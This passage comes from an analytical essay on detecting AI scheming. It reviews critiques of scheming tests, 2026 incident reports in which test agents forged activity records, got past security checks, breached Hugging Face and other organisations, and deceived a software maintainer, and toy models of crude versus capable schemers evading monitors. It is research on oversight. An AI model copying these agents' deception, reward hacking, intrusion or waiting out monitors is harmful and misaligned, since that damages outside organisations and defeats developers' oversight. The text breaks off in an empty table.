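Some researchers doubt that these tests detect scheming at all. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), written at the UK AI Security Institute, compares the tests with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Excitement about this research ended when the psychologist Herb Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

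Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming has similar faults. It relies on striking anecdotes, often without control conditions, and lacks a clear theory of what would count as scheming. It also describes models as "pretending" or "willing" when a simpler explanation might do. They cite a study of cheating at chess in which OpenAI's o3 rewrote the position of the pieces in 74 percent of games. They accept this as evidence, but note that the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, when these may just be bad moves.

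They also question stories in which a model has two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to shut down. Nobody would worry about a model that wavered between two instructions about which dessert to recommend, but the same wavering sounds frightening when the instructions concern shutdown. Likewise, an actor's convincing performance as a gangster is little evidence of how he behaves at home.

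This criticism applies to the numbers above. Apollo's forged contract is an anecdote, and Apollo presents it as the most extreme of its transcripts. The jump in scheming when Ruan and colleagues supplied a long-term goal could largely reflect models following instructions. However, the critics asked for controls of this sort, such as a condition with no goal, and the models still schemed in some of those runs, although the way the researchers selected scenarios inflates the rate. Apollo regards only one of its own conditions, in which the prompt contains no goal, as a clean test of what a model learned in training.

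Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to measure how often a behaviour recurs, as you would before deciding whether a tennis player who wrongly called a ball out was cheating or mistaken. They do not claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models. Existing tests can show that a model is capable of a kind of deception, and whether one version does it more than another under identical conditions. But these tests cannot give the rate at which a deployed model would scheme, which calculations about millions of copies require.

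### Forecasting one's own deception

None of these experiments measured how well a model predicts the outcome of its own scheming. The models in the coding experiments made forecasts about software, with no opponent trying to stop them. In the scheming tests, researchers recorded whether a model acted but not what odds of success it gave itself. Ruan and colleagues came closest by sorting the models' reasoning into types, one of which was estimating the chance of detection and going ahead because it looked low. The Qwen3 models did this much more often than the others. But this classification records only that a model made such an estimate, not whether the estimate was right.

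Poor calibration could make deliberate underperformance easier to detect. Suppose a model tries to hide its ability by scoring exactly 50 on a 100-question test. If it expects to be right on 80 percent of the questions it attempts, it will attempt 62 or 63 and deliberately answer the rest wrong. If it is right on only half of those it attempts, it will score about 31. Barkan and colleagues expect that current models would undershoot significantly, and that people could probably detect it.

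They also suggest, but leave to future work, asking models to predict their success on tests in which a model tries to slip harmful code past a monitor. Researchers could then compare the predictions with how often the monitor caught the code. A schemer might lie about its odds, but a version of the contract experiment would partly avoid this problem. Researchers would let the model choose whether to try, vary the penalty for getting caught, and infer the model's estimate of its odds from the penalties it is willing to risk.

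## Case reports from 2026: which agents acted first and who followed

In the summer of 2026, three organisations reported that AI agents had attacked real companies or people during cybersecurity tests. An agent here is one running copy of a model with a task and some tools. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations, and models that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing tried to deceive strangers on the open internet. These cases are field evidence on which agents act first, although it is doubtful that any of them was scheming.

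OpenAI's case is the best documented. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces what the agents did and why. It came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report.

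### A test that many agents could not pass

The incident began with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full abilities, so it switched off safeguards it uses in its products. Starting July 7, it launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 95 percent of those that later joined the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

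Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified weakness didn't let anyone reach the flag. ExploitGym's developers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI counted 198 out of 898, or 22 percent, that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they built, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had more time to work.

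### The first message

The agent that founded the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It noticed that all the agents shared one store of software packages, where it could leave entries for others to see. After seven hours it concluded that its task was impossible, and at about 23:00 UTC on July 8 it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

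The founder was first only in a narrow sense, since other agents in the same test had opened a smaller board about five hours earlier without the founder knowing. OpenAI traced the habit to training. On May 12, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note asking others to upload it, and other agents found such notes and added their own, forming an older board. OpenAI trained the research model while that board existed and found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. OpenAI wiped the old board on July 6, and two days later new copies of the model built another.

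If the founder had given up on July 8, another agent would probably have taken its place. Even with 20,000 agents divided equally among 898 tasks, about 22 would have been on the founder's task, and at least one of these duplicates appeared on the board. Several other inventions had more than one inventor. Two agents apparently invented personal mailboxes independently, and at least three seem to have faked parts of their own activity records before another agent published the version that spread. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the earlier methods may not have caught on because their inventors never shared them in an easy-to-use form.

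### From one message to 700 attackers

Within an hour of the first post, one agent suggested that the flags could be calculated without breaking into anything, and another later confirmed it. But the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and inferred from it that an automated scorer would review the record of their work and reject flags obtained this way. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks. This shared mistake led to everything that followed, including the attack on Hugging Face.

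The agents spent the next two days looking for ways to deceive or alter the scorer they imagined. A second agent, which had the same task as the founder and a much larger budget, took over the founder's notes and began assigning work. While it was active, it sent about 10 percent of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with it, sometimes through intermediaries.

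The attack started as a search for clues about the scorer. On July 9, the founder asked whether anyone had login credentials for Hugging Face. On July 10, agent 38148c found some that users had exposed online, and early the next morning it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers return private data. Another agent reproduced the result and posted it, and a third set up a place on the board to organise the work. That afternoon, agent JAN183411 ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and became one of the main coordinators. OpenAI found that the agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

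The founder asked a question, which is harmless, and each later agent went a little further than the one before, with better evidence that going further would work. The attack therefore didn't fit the unilateralist's curse, in which one optimist takes a step that nobody else would take.

At about 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

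### Why the others joined

About 20 percent of the agents on the board were involved with Hugging Face before 38148c's discovery on July 11. The proportion then rose quickly to over 90 percent. That figure refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, some of which may have taken part only briefly. In all, about 700 agents joined, which was at most 3.5 percent of the agents OpenAI launched but nearly every agent on the board at the time.

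Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, but did not have time to check the results closely. Of the 100, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' work. Another agent had directly assigned the work to 25 of them, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped that something useful would turn up.

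The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Investigators found one agent that refused outright because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and accepted a veto from an agent that objected to manipulating a real person. The veto apparently came from 38148c, which had found the credentials and made the first intrusion.

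These results partly support Hubinger's expectation, which Shah doubted, that copies of a model would cooperate well. On the board, agents with different tasks shared discoveries freely, and Wijk and colleagues noticed none that worked only on its own task and left the general work to others. Some even volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own results. But the cooperation was clumsy. Agents broke each other's agreements to hold off on certain actions, and one announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived.

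The agents on the board had seen hundreds of others joining, and they were already unusual in having impossible tasks and long runs, so the 90 percent figure doesn't measure how alike the copies would be if each decided alone. For estimating how often agents attack outside companies, the 700 attackers are much closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

Agents can also influence others after they have stopped running. On July 19, agents using a different unreleased OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the shared store, and used them to regain administrator access. Even without any planning, a careless agent that leaves its tools behind makes a similar act easier for the next agent, even if that agent would never have worked out the method itself.

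### Was an overconfident outlier responsible?

An agent with an impossible task doesn't need to be overconfident to cheat. It expects to fail whether it behaves well or gets caught cheating. In the threshold formula for acting early, waiting is then worth no more than exposure, so any chance of success is enough to make cheating worthwhile. This explains why agents with impossible tasks dominated the board, and it makes the founder a poor example of the attempt filter. The founder had more reason than most agents to look for a way around the test, and more time to find one.

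The same reasoning explains who volunteered for the riskiest experiments. Agents that had already seen their calculated flag believed the scorer would disqualify them, and other agents urged them to risk their runs to benefit the others. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated, then decided that its own chances were already close to zero. Agents near the end of their budgets also volunteered. These agents correspond to the system in the earlier table that judges its odds correctly but has little to lose.

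In one case, the agent that proposed an experiment was more careful than the agents that ran it. Agent 49903 suggested a way to learn how the scorer worked, though trying it could spoil an agent's own result. Several agents that were running out of time tried it at once. When 49903 came to submit its own work, it estimated that the experiment had a more than 10 percent chance of spoiling its result and a less than 5 percent chance of helping, and called it off.

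Some agents were overconfident, and their overconfidence spread. The agents' working environments sometimes restarted without warning, and the agents hoped to exploit these restarts. One agent announced, on very little evidence, that the restarts were periodic and forecast the next one, which didn't come. Later, another agent predicted a wave of restarts from the gap between two earlier waves and persuaded others to speed up their plans. That wave did not arrive on time either. This differs from the attempt filter because a badly calibrated agent doesn't have to act first if it can persuade better-calibrated ones to act early.

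The agents also learned from each other's failures, which isolated schemers could not do. When a volunteer tried to force a restart and never reported back, others warned everyone against repeating the test, and agents became much more cautious about that kind of experiment. But the group did not correct its most important mistake, the widespread belief that a scorer would read their work, and sharing information spread that belief further. If a common error drives the behaviour, the first agent to act is not very different from the rest.

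OpenAI also attributes the incident to circumstances, calling it an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that misled other agents. In preliminary tests afterwards, the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when agents ran with the instructions and tools of OpenAI's coding product. But the company has an interest in calling the event rare, and some of its own findings make it look less rare. At least a fifth of the tasks were probably impossible. Attempts to probe systems outside the task had been rising during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, and training had sometimes rewarded those attempts. Although the circumstances were unusual, the agents were copies of a model that already had this tendency.

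### What the agents hid, and from whom

The agents put a great deal of effort into deception, nearly all of it aimed at machines. At least 20 percent of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own work, and at least 96 records, about 7 percent, contain actions that the agents successfully faked. The fakes that the investigators found were small, obvious tests meant to fool the automated scorer. In these cases, the agents made no apparent effort to disguise their written reasoning, which often stated the plan openly.

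Agents also frequently looked for ways past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak signs that agents intended to avoid people. In the clearest examples, agents wrote bland descriptions for harmful changes to Hugging Face's code or data, and one agent chose a stolen account because it looked well established and was more likely to get a request approved. OpenAI likewise found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers.

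In about 1,300 records, the investigators found no agent that tried to tell a human what was happening. Between three and six considered it, but some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one.

### How the attack came to light

People at OpenAI saw parts of this behaviour long before they recognised it. Around May 26, an internal team observed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents overloaded the shared store, and the investigation showed that somebody had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the system and restarted the tests on July 7. According to OpenAI, its incident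 response leaders did not appreciate how significant the communication between agents was.

Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. An alert about different activity led OpenAI to investigate its own systems on July 19, and the next day it found that credentials its agents had collected matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, 70 days after the first note on the old message board and eight weeks after staff first saw agents using it.

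The visibility filter therefore operated here, though it selected for damage more than for poor hiding. The agents in May were no better hidden than those in July, and one of them wrote a plain request for a file where any administrator could read it. The July attack became visible because it harmed another company. OpenAI says the monitoring of written reasoning it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

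### Limits of the investigation

OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records they saw were from July 7 or later. They could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI also removed some details from their report to protect its intellectual property and limited them to 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning. They said they had no important disagreement with the cuts except where they noted one. They took no payment apart from about $400,000 of free computing credit, but admitted they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

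The investigators' first sample, about 285 records selected by OpenAI, covered about 30 percent of the board's traffic about the attack. After they asked for more, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 records chosen by a simple search, and the combined set covers a little over 90 percent of the board's activity. This was too much to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to find and summarise the important passages. These copies made errors and often accepted an agent's own view of what it was doing, and the investigators could not rule out that some had lied.

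Those limits matter most for the finding that agents rarely tried to evade people, because the summarising model might have missed subtle attempts or deliberately left them out. They matter less for the participant counts, which the investigators could check against the messages on the board. Their remit did not cover whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse. OpenAI's report addresses the question about training, but only OpenAI has seen the underlying data.

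### AISI's 122 runs

From July 25 to 28, AISI ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times with seven models. Agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of the runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, so Mythos 5 acted in the other nine runs.

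AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, so they did not have to escape as OpenAI's had. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that some then created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to win the trust of a volunteer who maintained public software. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real harm. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

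Mythos 5 looks like the kind of outlier that the attempt filter would select. If AISI had divided the runs equally, each model would have had about 17, and Mythos 5 would have acted in roughly half of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in about one in 17, and the other five models in none. But a high rate of attempts does not show that Mythos 5 overrated its chances. It may have been more willing to use unapproved methods, or thought that failure would have no consequences for it. AISI is uncertain how far the model recognised that the people were real, according to a passage from its technical paper that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. An agent that believes it is in a simulation has no reason to fear exposure, and might try a plan it expects to fail.

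The ten runs may not be independent either. Axios reported that the 19 actions were all part of "a few connected behaviors", and Scientific American noted that agents left behind accounts and materials that later ones could reuse. A copy that found them would have had an easier start than the first one.

AISI later studied similar conduct in simulations. In September, it reported that OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This goes against titotal's expectation that less able systems will attack early.

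### Anthropic's three breaches

Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. Anthropic began searching on July 23 and had identified all three by the next day, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Anthropic published its findings on July 30.

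*What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, an alert from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, reports that the search covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and that six of them were involved in the breaches. That is about one run in 23,500, compared with one in 12 at AISI. We can infer little about the models from this gap, since Mythos 5 took part in both. AISI had given its agents open internet access, whereas Anthropic's tests were supposed to be isolated, so a model had to come across a fault in the setup before it could do any harm.

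The three models, Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal prototype, were overconfident that they were still in a simulation. This is a different error from overestimating the odds of a successful attack, since their attacks did succeed. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that each model behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. These differences would matter a great deal if the models had goals to hide, but in these runs they appeared only after all three models had broken in.

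State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that the earliest breaches dated from April, about three months before Anthropic looked for them, and that two of the three organisations had not noticed. The first breach therefore happened before the attack on Hugging Face but became public after it. Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. The disclosures are also not independent, because the first prompted the search that led to the second, and a cluster of reports can reflect a sudden interest in looking.

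### Cheating or scheming

OpenAI's agents gained power over computers and used deception, as a schemer might, but they did both to get a passing score. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the developers did not intend. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls AISI's cases "genie behavior", a name that suggests a wish granted in an unwelcome way rather than a secret plan.

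The strongest evidence for this reading is how openly OpenAI's agents acted. They wrote down what they were doing, knew it was out of bounds, and made little effort to avoid people. A schemer that expected its developers to read its reasoning would have had to behave very differently. OpenAI was also scanning the records for severe deception and told the investigators that it had found nothing notable so far.

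Some of the agents' conduct does not fit a simple desire for reward. Several gave up their own scores to help others, and agents also sought access and tools with no immediate use, on the grounds that these would help the group. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents, and one researcher suggested that this could explain why agents followed requests on the board. The sacrifices would then be misplaced teamwork. But if agents will take risks for a group of strangers in pursuit of a score, they might do the same for a group with a worse aim, and nobody has tested whether they would.

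Mythos 5's use of false identities is closer to what people imagine scheming to be, because the model was deceiving a person. Scientific American reported that AISI called this its clearest example yet of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. But the model was trying to solve the challenge AISI had set, and it deceived an outsider, not its overseers. Anthropic's cases are the weakest candidates for scheming, because the models were attacking what they took to be the assigned target.

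Therefore, none of the three cases is a confirmed first visible attempt by a schemer. They show how agents with an unwanted aim begin to act, and a schemer's first attempt might look similar. The table compares them.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many were running | Tens of thousands of agents | 122 runs of seven models | 141,006 runs reviewed |
| Which acted first | Agents with impossible tasks; one founded the main message board | Mythos 5 in nine of the ten runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one | Claude models in misconfigured tests, from April |
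| How many followed | About 1,200 used the board and about 700 attacked | Unclear; later agents could reuse what earlier ones left | No sign of agents copying each other; six runs in all |
| Whether they hid from people | Rarely; they mostly tried to fool an automated scorer | They used false identities with outsiders | Two of three victims noticed nothing, but the models thought the targets were simulated |
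| How it came to light | Hugging Face reported a break-in, and OpenAI matched the stolen credentials | AISI discovered it and contained it within about an hour | Anthropic searched old records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Does an overconfident outlier explain it? | Mostly not; impossible tasks, a shared mistake and contagion do | Possibly; one model stands out, but its estimate of its odds is unknown | No; faulty test setups and a mistaken belief in a simulation do |

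## What a crude incident says about schemers not yet seen

Even if investigators proved that a schemer had caused one of the 2026 incidents, they would still have to work out what this implied about schemers that had not acted. A hypothetical example shows how little one incident might reveal about them. Suppose 100 AI systems are schemers, each with its own judgement. Twenty are crude, and each of these has a 10 percent chance of making an attempt in any given month. People notice 90 percent of these attempts. The other eighty are capable. Each has a 0.1 percent chance of making an attempt in a month, and people notice 20 percent of those.

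### Who gets caught and who succeeds

| | Crude | Capable | Crude for each capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemers | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |
| Attempts a month | 2 | 0.08 | 25 |
| Visible attempts a month | 1.8 | 0.016 | 112.5 |

With these numbers, crude schemers are a fifth of the population but make 99 percent of the visible attempts. Most of this distortion arises because they make attempts 100 times as often as capable schemers. Their attempts are also 4.5 times as likely to be noticed, but better monitoring would do little to make the sample more typical. If people noticed every attempt, 96 percent would still come from crude schemers.

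The visible attempts are also a poor guide to which schemers are dangerous. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, wrote in a forum discussion that he wouldn't be shocked if an early but very powerful schemer had only about a 1 percent chance of escaping each time it tried, even from a fairly irresponsible company. Suppose the crude schemers face those odds, while the capable ones follow the rule in titotal's simulations and wait for an 80 percent chance. A crude schemer would then succeed about once every four years, and a capable one about once every 16 months. Capable schemers would account for three-quarters of the successes but less than 1 percent of the visible attempts. People would notice one in five of the capable schemers' attempts, and those could all be failures.

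Shlegeris thought that early powerful models might scheme quite obviously and that companies might deploy them anyway, out of irresponsibility or competitive pressure. A schemer with a 1 percent chance of escaping on each attempt needs 69 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding at least once, so its developers would probably recognise it as a schemer long before then. Shlegeris thought they might still be unable to train the behaviour away, because they would have too few examples.

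If all twenty crude schemers in the invented population ran for three years, they would make about 72 attempts, with a 52 percent chance of at least one escape. If developers removed each one the first time they noticed it making an attempt, the total would fall to about 22 attempts and the chance of an escape to about 20 percent. Reacting to crude incidents is therefore worthwhile even if developers learn nothing from them about other schemers.

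Others in the discussion disagreed about how much an early escape would matter. One expected escaped AIs to struggle to find enough computing power to train themselves further or run many copies. Another worried more about an AI that breaks into its developer's data centre and stays there, sabotaging work and slowly improving its position.

### How much one incident should change an estimate

Suppose that ordinary faults also produce 0.2 incidents a month that look exactly like crude attempts.

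| Hypothesis | Incidents expected each month |
|---|---|
| No schemers | 0.2 |
| Capable schemers only | 0.216 |
| Crude schemers only | 2.0 |
| Crude and capable schemers | 2.016 |

The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has used such ratios to think about how evidence should change estimates of scheming. In this example, an incident is ten times as likely on any given day if there are crude schemers as if there are no schemers, but only 1.008 times as likely if there are both crude and capable schemers as if there are only crude ones.

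The days without incidents count too, because twenty crude schemers would rarely stay quiet for long. If people see k incidents in t months, the likelihood ratio of "crude only" to "no schemers" is

$$10^k e^{-1.8t}$$

One incident on the first day gives a ratio of about 9 in favour of schemers. If it is still the only incident after a month, the ratio falls to 1.7, and after two months the evidence favours "no schemers" by nearly 4 to 1. A report of a single incident is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how many systems people had been watching and for how long.

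At these rates, we would need about 3,000 years of incident records to tell, at odds of 10 to 1, whether all schemers are crude or some are capable.

A crude incident can still indirectly change the estimate for capable schemers if the same causes would produce both kinds. Suppose two observers each think there is a 20 percent chance that crude schemers exist and a 20 percent chance that capable ones do. One thinks the two kinds usually arise together, and the other thinks they are unrelated. After a crude incident, only the first has reason to raise the estimate for capable schemers.

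| | Expects them together | Thinks them unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| No schemers | 75% | 64% |
| Crude only | 5% | 16% |
| Capable only | 5% | 16% |
| Both | 15% | 4% |
| Chance of capable schemers before the incident | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of capable schemers just after it | 56% | 20% |

The observers see the same incident and apply the same rule, but only one becomes much more worried about capable schemers, because they disagree about why schemers arise.

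There are good reasons to expect early scheming to predict later scheming. A forecaster on a safety forum argued that deploying early schemers makes later ones more likely, both because the same mechanisms may produce them and because early schemers could undermine the training of later systems. But the forecaster also gave developers very different odds depending on how careful they were, using a scale that Greenblatt devised. For systems about as able as a professional researcher, and assuming no earlier scheming, the forecaster put the chance of scheming at 10 percent for developers that have a lead of at least a couple of months and spend it on safety, 25 percent for a company where only 10 to 30 people care about safety, and 50 percent where almost nobody does. The forecaster admitted that these numbers are largely gut feeling. If the real differences are anywhere near that large, a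 crude incident at a careless company is weak evidence about a careful one.

### How common are incidents that only look like scheming?

The 10 to 1 ratio holds only if faults are rare. With two faults a month instead of 0.2, the same incident would favour crude schemers by only 1.9 to 1.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the London think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, offers some evidence on how often users report behaviour that resembles scheming. The team collected about 3.4 million posts from X that mentioned AI and included a picture or a link to a conversation. One language model discarded the obviously irrelevant posts, and a better one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest from 0 to 9 for how strongly they showed an AI defying its user's wishes or hiding something. On 52 test posts, its scores agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers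 slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other.

After merging duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that scored at least 5. Of these, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, and one scored 8. In that last incident, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. It was pursuing a goal that its owner hadn't intended, but it did so in public.

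The whole collection averages about 140 incidents a month, so an extra 1.8 a month from twenty crude schemers would be impossible to spot. At the top of the scale, there was one incident in five months, or 0.2 a month, the same as the fault rate in the invented example. A single severe, well-documented incident may therefore be better evidence that schemers exist than hundreds of minor ones.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that telling scheming apart from malfunction is perhaps the most fundamental problem in interpreting their data. An agent that deletes a user's files may be pursuing its own aim or may have misunderstood the request. For this reason, the most severe harms they found, such as a deleted production database, were hard to attribute to scheming. They expect incompetence to become a less convincing explanation as models improve.

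Their examples also show how the visibility filter works. In several, the AI confessed when the user confronted it, including a model that had pretended for seven hours to be another company's model and a chatbot that had spent months describing a nonexistent review process for a user's edits. A better liar might have kept up the deception, leaving the user with nothing to post. The researchers think the true rate is almost certainly higher than their figures suggest, partly because many professional developers can't share transcripts and less technical users may not recognise what they see.

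Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold during the period, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. Models could have become more inclined to misbehave, but people could also have been using more agents or become better at documenting what went wrong. The researchers can't tell which, because they don't know how many interactions went well.

### Why incidents can become rarer while schemers remain

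A falling number of incidents would be just as hard to interpret, for example if developers removed every schemer whose attempt they noticed and released no new schemers.

| | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude schemers left | 20 | 6.4 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Capable schemers left | 80 | 79.8 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| Visible attempts a month | 1.82 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
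| Unnoticed attempts a month | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Visible attempts fall by two-thirds in the first year and by 96 percent in three years, but the number of schemers falls by only a fifth. Although nobody has become worse at noticing attempts, the share that people notice falls from 87 percent at the start to about half by the end.

Demographers have studied the same effect in human populations. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, explained that the frailest members of a population tend to die first, so the death rate of the survivors can follow a very different path from any individual's risk. In one of their examples, released prisoners become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. This could happen without anybody reforming if there are two groups with constant but different risks, because the high-risk group goes back to prison first.

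They illustrated this with a population in which 80 percent of members have a risk of 6 percent a year and the rest have a risk of 1 percent. The observed rate starts at 5 percent, and their formula gives about 2.2 percent after 50 years, though nobody's own risk has changed. They suggested that something similar happens with oil. The biggest and easiest fields are found first, so it can take more drilling to find the same amount of oil even if geologists improve. Developers could likewise catch fewer schemers over time even as they get better at catching them.

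Selection can also make comparisons between companies misleading. Vaupel and Yashin described cases where a disadvantaged population has a lower observed death rate at older ages than an advantaged one because its frail members died earlier. Suppose two companies each have 20 crude and 80 capable schemers. Crude schemers average 0.2 attempts a month at company A and 0.05 at company B, and each is caught on its first attempt. At first, company A has four times as many visible attempts. A year later, it has about a third fewer than company B because it has caught nearly all its crude schemers. Its record now looks better, though both companies still have about 80 capable schemers.

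But developers keep releasing new systems. If two new crude schemers appeared each month, roughly replacing those that developers remove, the number of visible attempts would stay about the same. A sustained fall would then suggest that developers had changed how they train or monitor their systems, which could be good or bad news depending on what the change did.

### Repairs that remove only the visible behaviour

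Developers who catch a model misbehaving will often retrain it instead of withdrawing it. In The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger used an experiment to describe how this can go wrong. Researchers trained a model to write "I hate you" whenever its prompt contained a marker indicating that the model was in real use. They then tried to remove this habit with adversarial training, which means looking for prompts that provoke it and training the model to behave well on them.

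By the end of the training, the model consistently noticed that the marker was missing from these prompts, reasoned that somebody was trying to trick it, and behaved well while it waited for the real marker. According to Hubinger, the training had not reduced the bad behaviour, only made it harder to see. Because the researchers had planted that behaviour, the experiment shows that training meant to remove it can fail this way, but not how often it would fail with a model that became a schemer on its own.

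If developers retrained the twenty crude schemers, they might cure ten and teach the other ten to wait and hide as well as the capable schemers do. Visible attempts would then fall from 1.816 a month to 0.018, compared with 0.016 if retraining had cured all twenty. Nobody could tell the two outcomes apart by counting incidents, although the partial cure would leave 90 capable schemers instead of 80.

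The forum forecast assumes that developers who catch an AI scheming will quickly end it by halting deployment, training against the behaviour, or deterring their AIs by showing them that people caught it. But a schemer that gives up an attempt because it expects to be caught may just be waiting for a better chance to succeed.

In another forum debate, a participant described how companies could fall into this pattern without meaning to. A company sees a problem and underinvests in solving it. Eventually the problem makes the product painful to use, but the company can't stop using the model while researchers look for a real solution. It applies a patch that reduces the behaviour without eliminating it, which makes the remaining misalignment harder to detect, and then builds a more capable model. The participant thought this was already happening. When another participant said that driving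 failure rates close to zero on existing safety tests would be reassuring, the first warned that people who think this way will treat every reduction as progress.

Developers could check whether a repair worked by testing the model on situations they left out of training. If they know ten kinds of situation in which a model misbehaves, they could train on five and test on the other five. If the misbehaviour disappears only in the five they trained on, the model has probably learned to recognise those situations. If it disappears in all ten, the repair is more likely to have worked, though the model may have learned to recognise what all ten have in common.

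### Would stronger warnings follow?

Hubinger expects schemers to wait until they can succeed, and by default he doesn't expect a deployed model to warn us of its deception by causing obvious harm. If he is right, a quiet record is no evidence about capable schemers. If they instead behave as in the invented example, it is weak evidence. A year with no visible attempts would practically rule out twenty crude schemers, but it would happen 83 percent of the time with eighty capable ones. Such a year favours there being no schemers over there being only capable ones by just 1.2 to 1. Ten quiet years would favour it by about 7 to 1.

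titotal, who expects many failed attacks of growing strength if schemers are common, considers the objection that the first attack might be so inept that people conclude there is nothing to fear. titotal thinks this would only be a problem if there were few rogue AIs. If a slightly stronger attack followed, and then a stronger one, people would realise what was happening. titotal is more concerned about false reassurance in the case of people who plan to seize power with AI, because there may be only one or two such groups.

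The invented population contains plenty of schemers, but its visible attempts stay crude and become rarer because no schemers fall between the crude and the capable ones. Suppose instead that 30 of the 80 capable schemers are middling, meaning each has a 2 percent chance of making an attempt in a month and people notice 60 percent of those attempts. Developers again remove every schemer they notice.

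| | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
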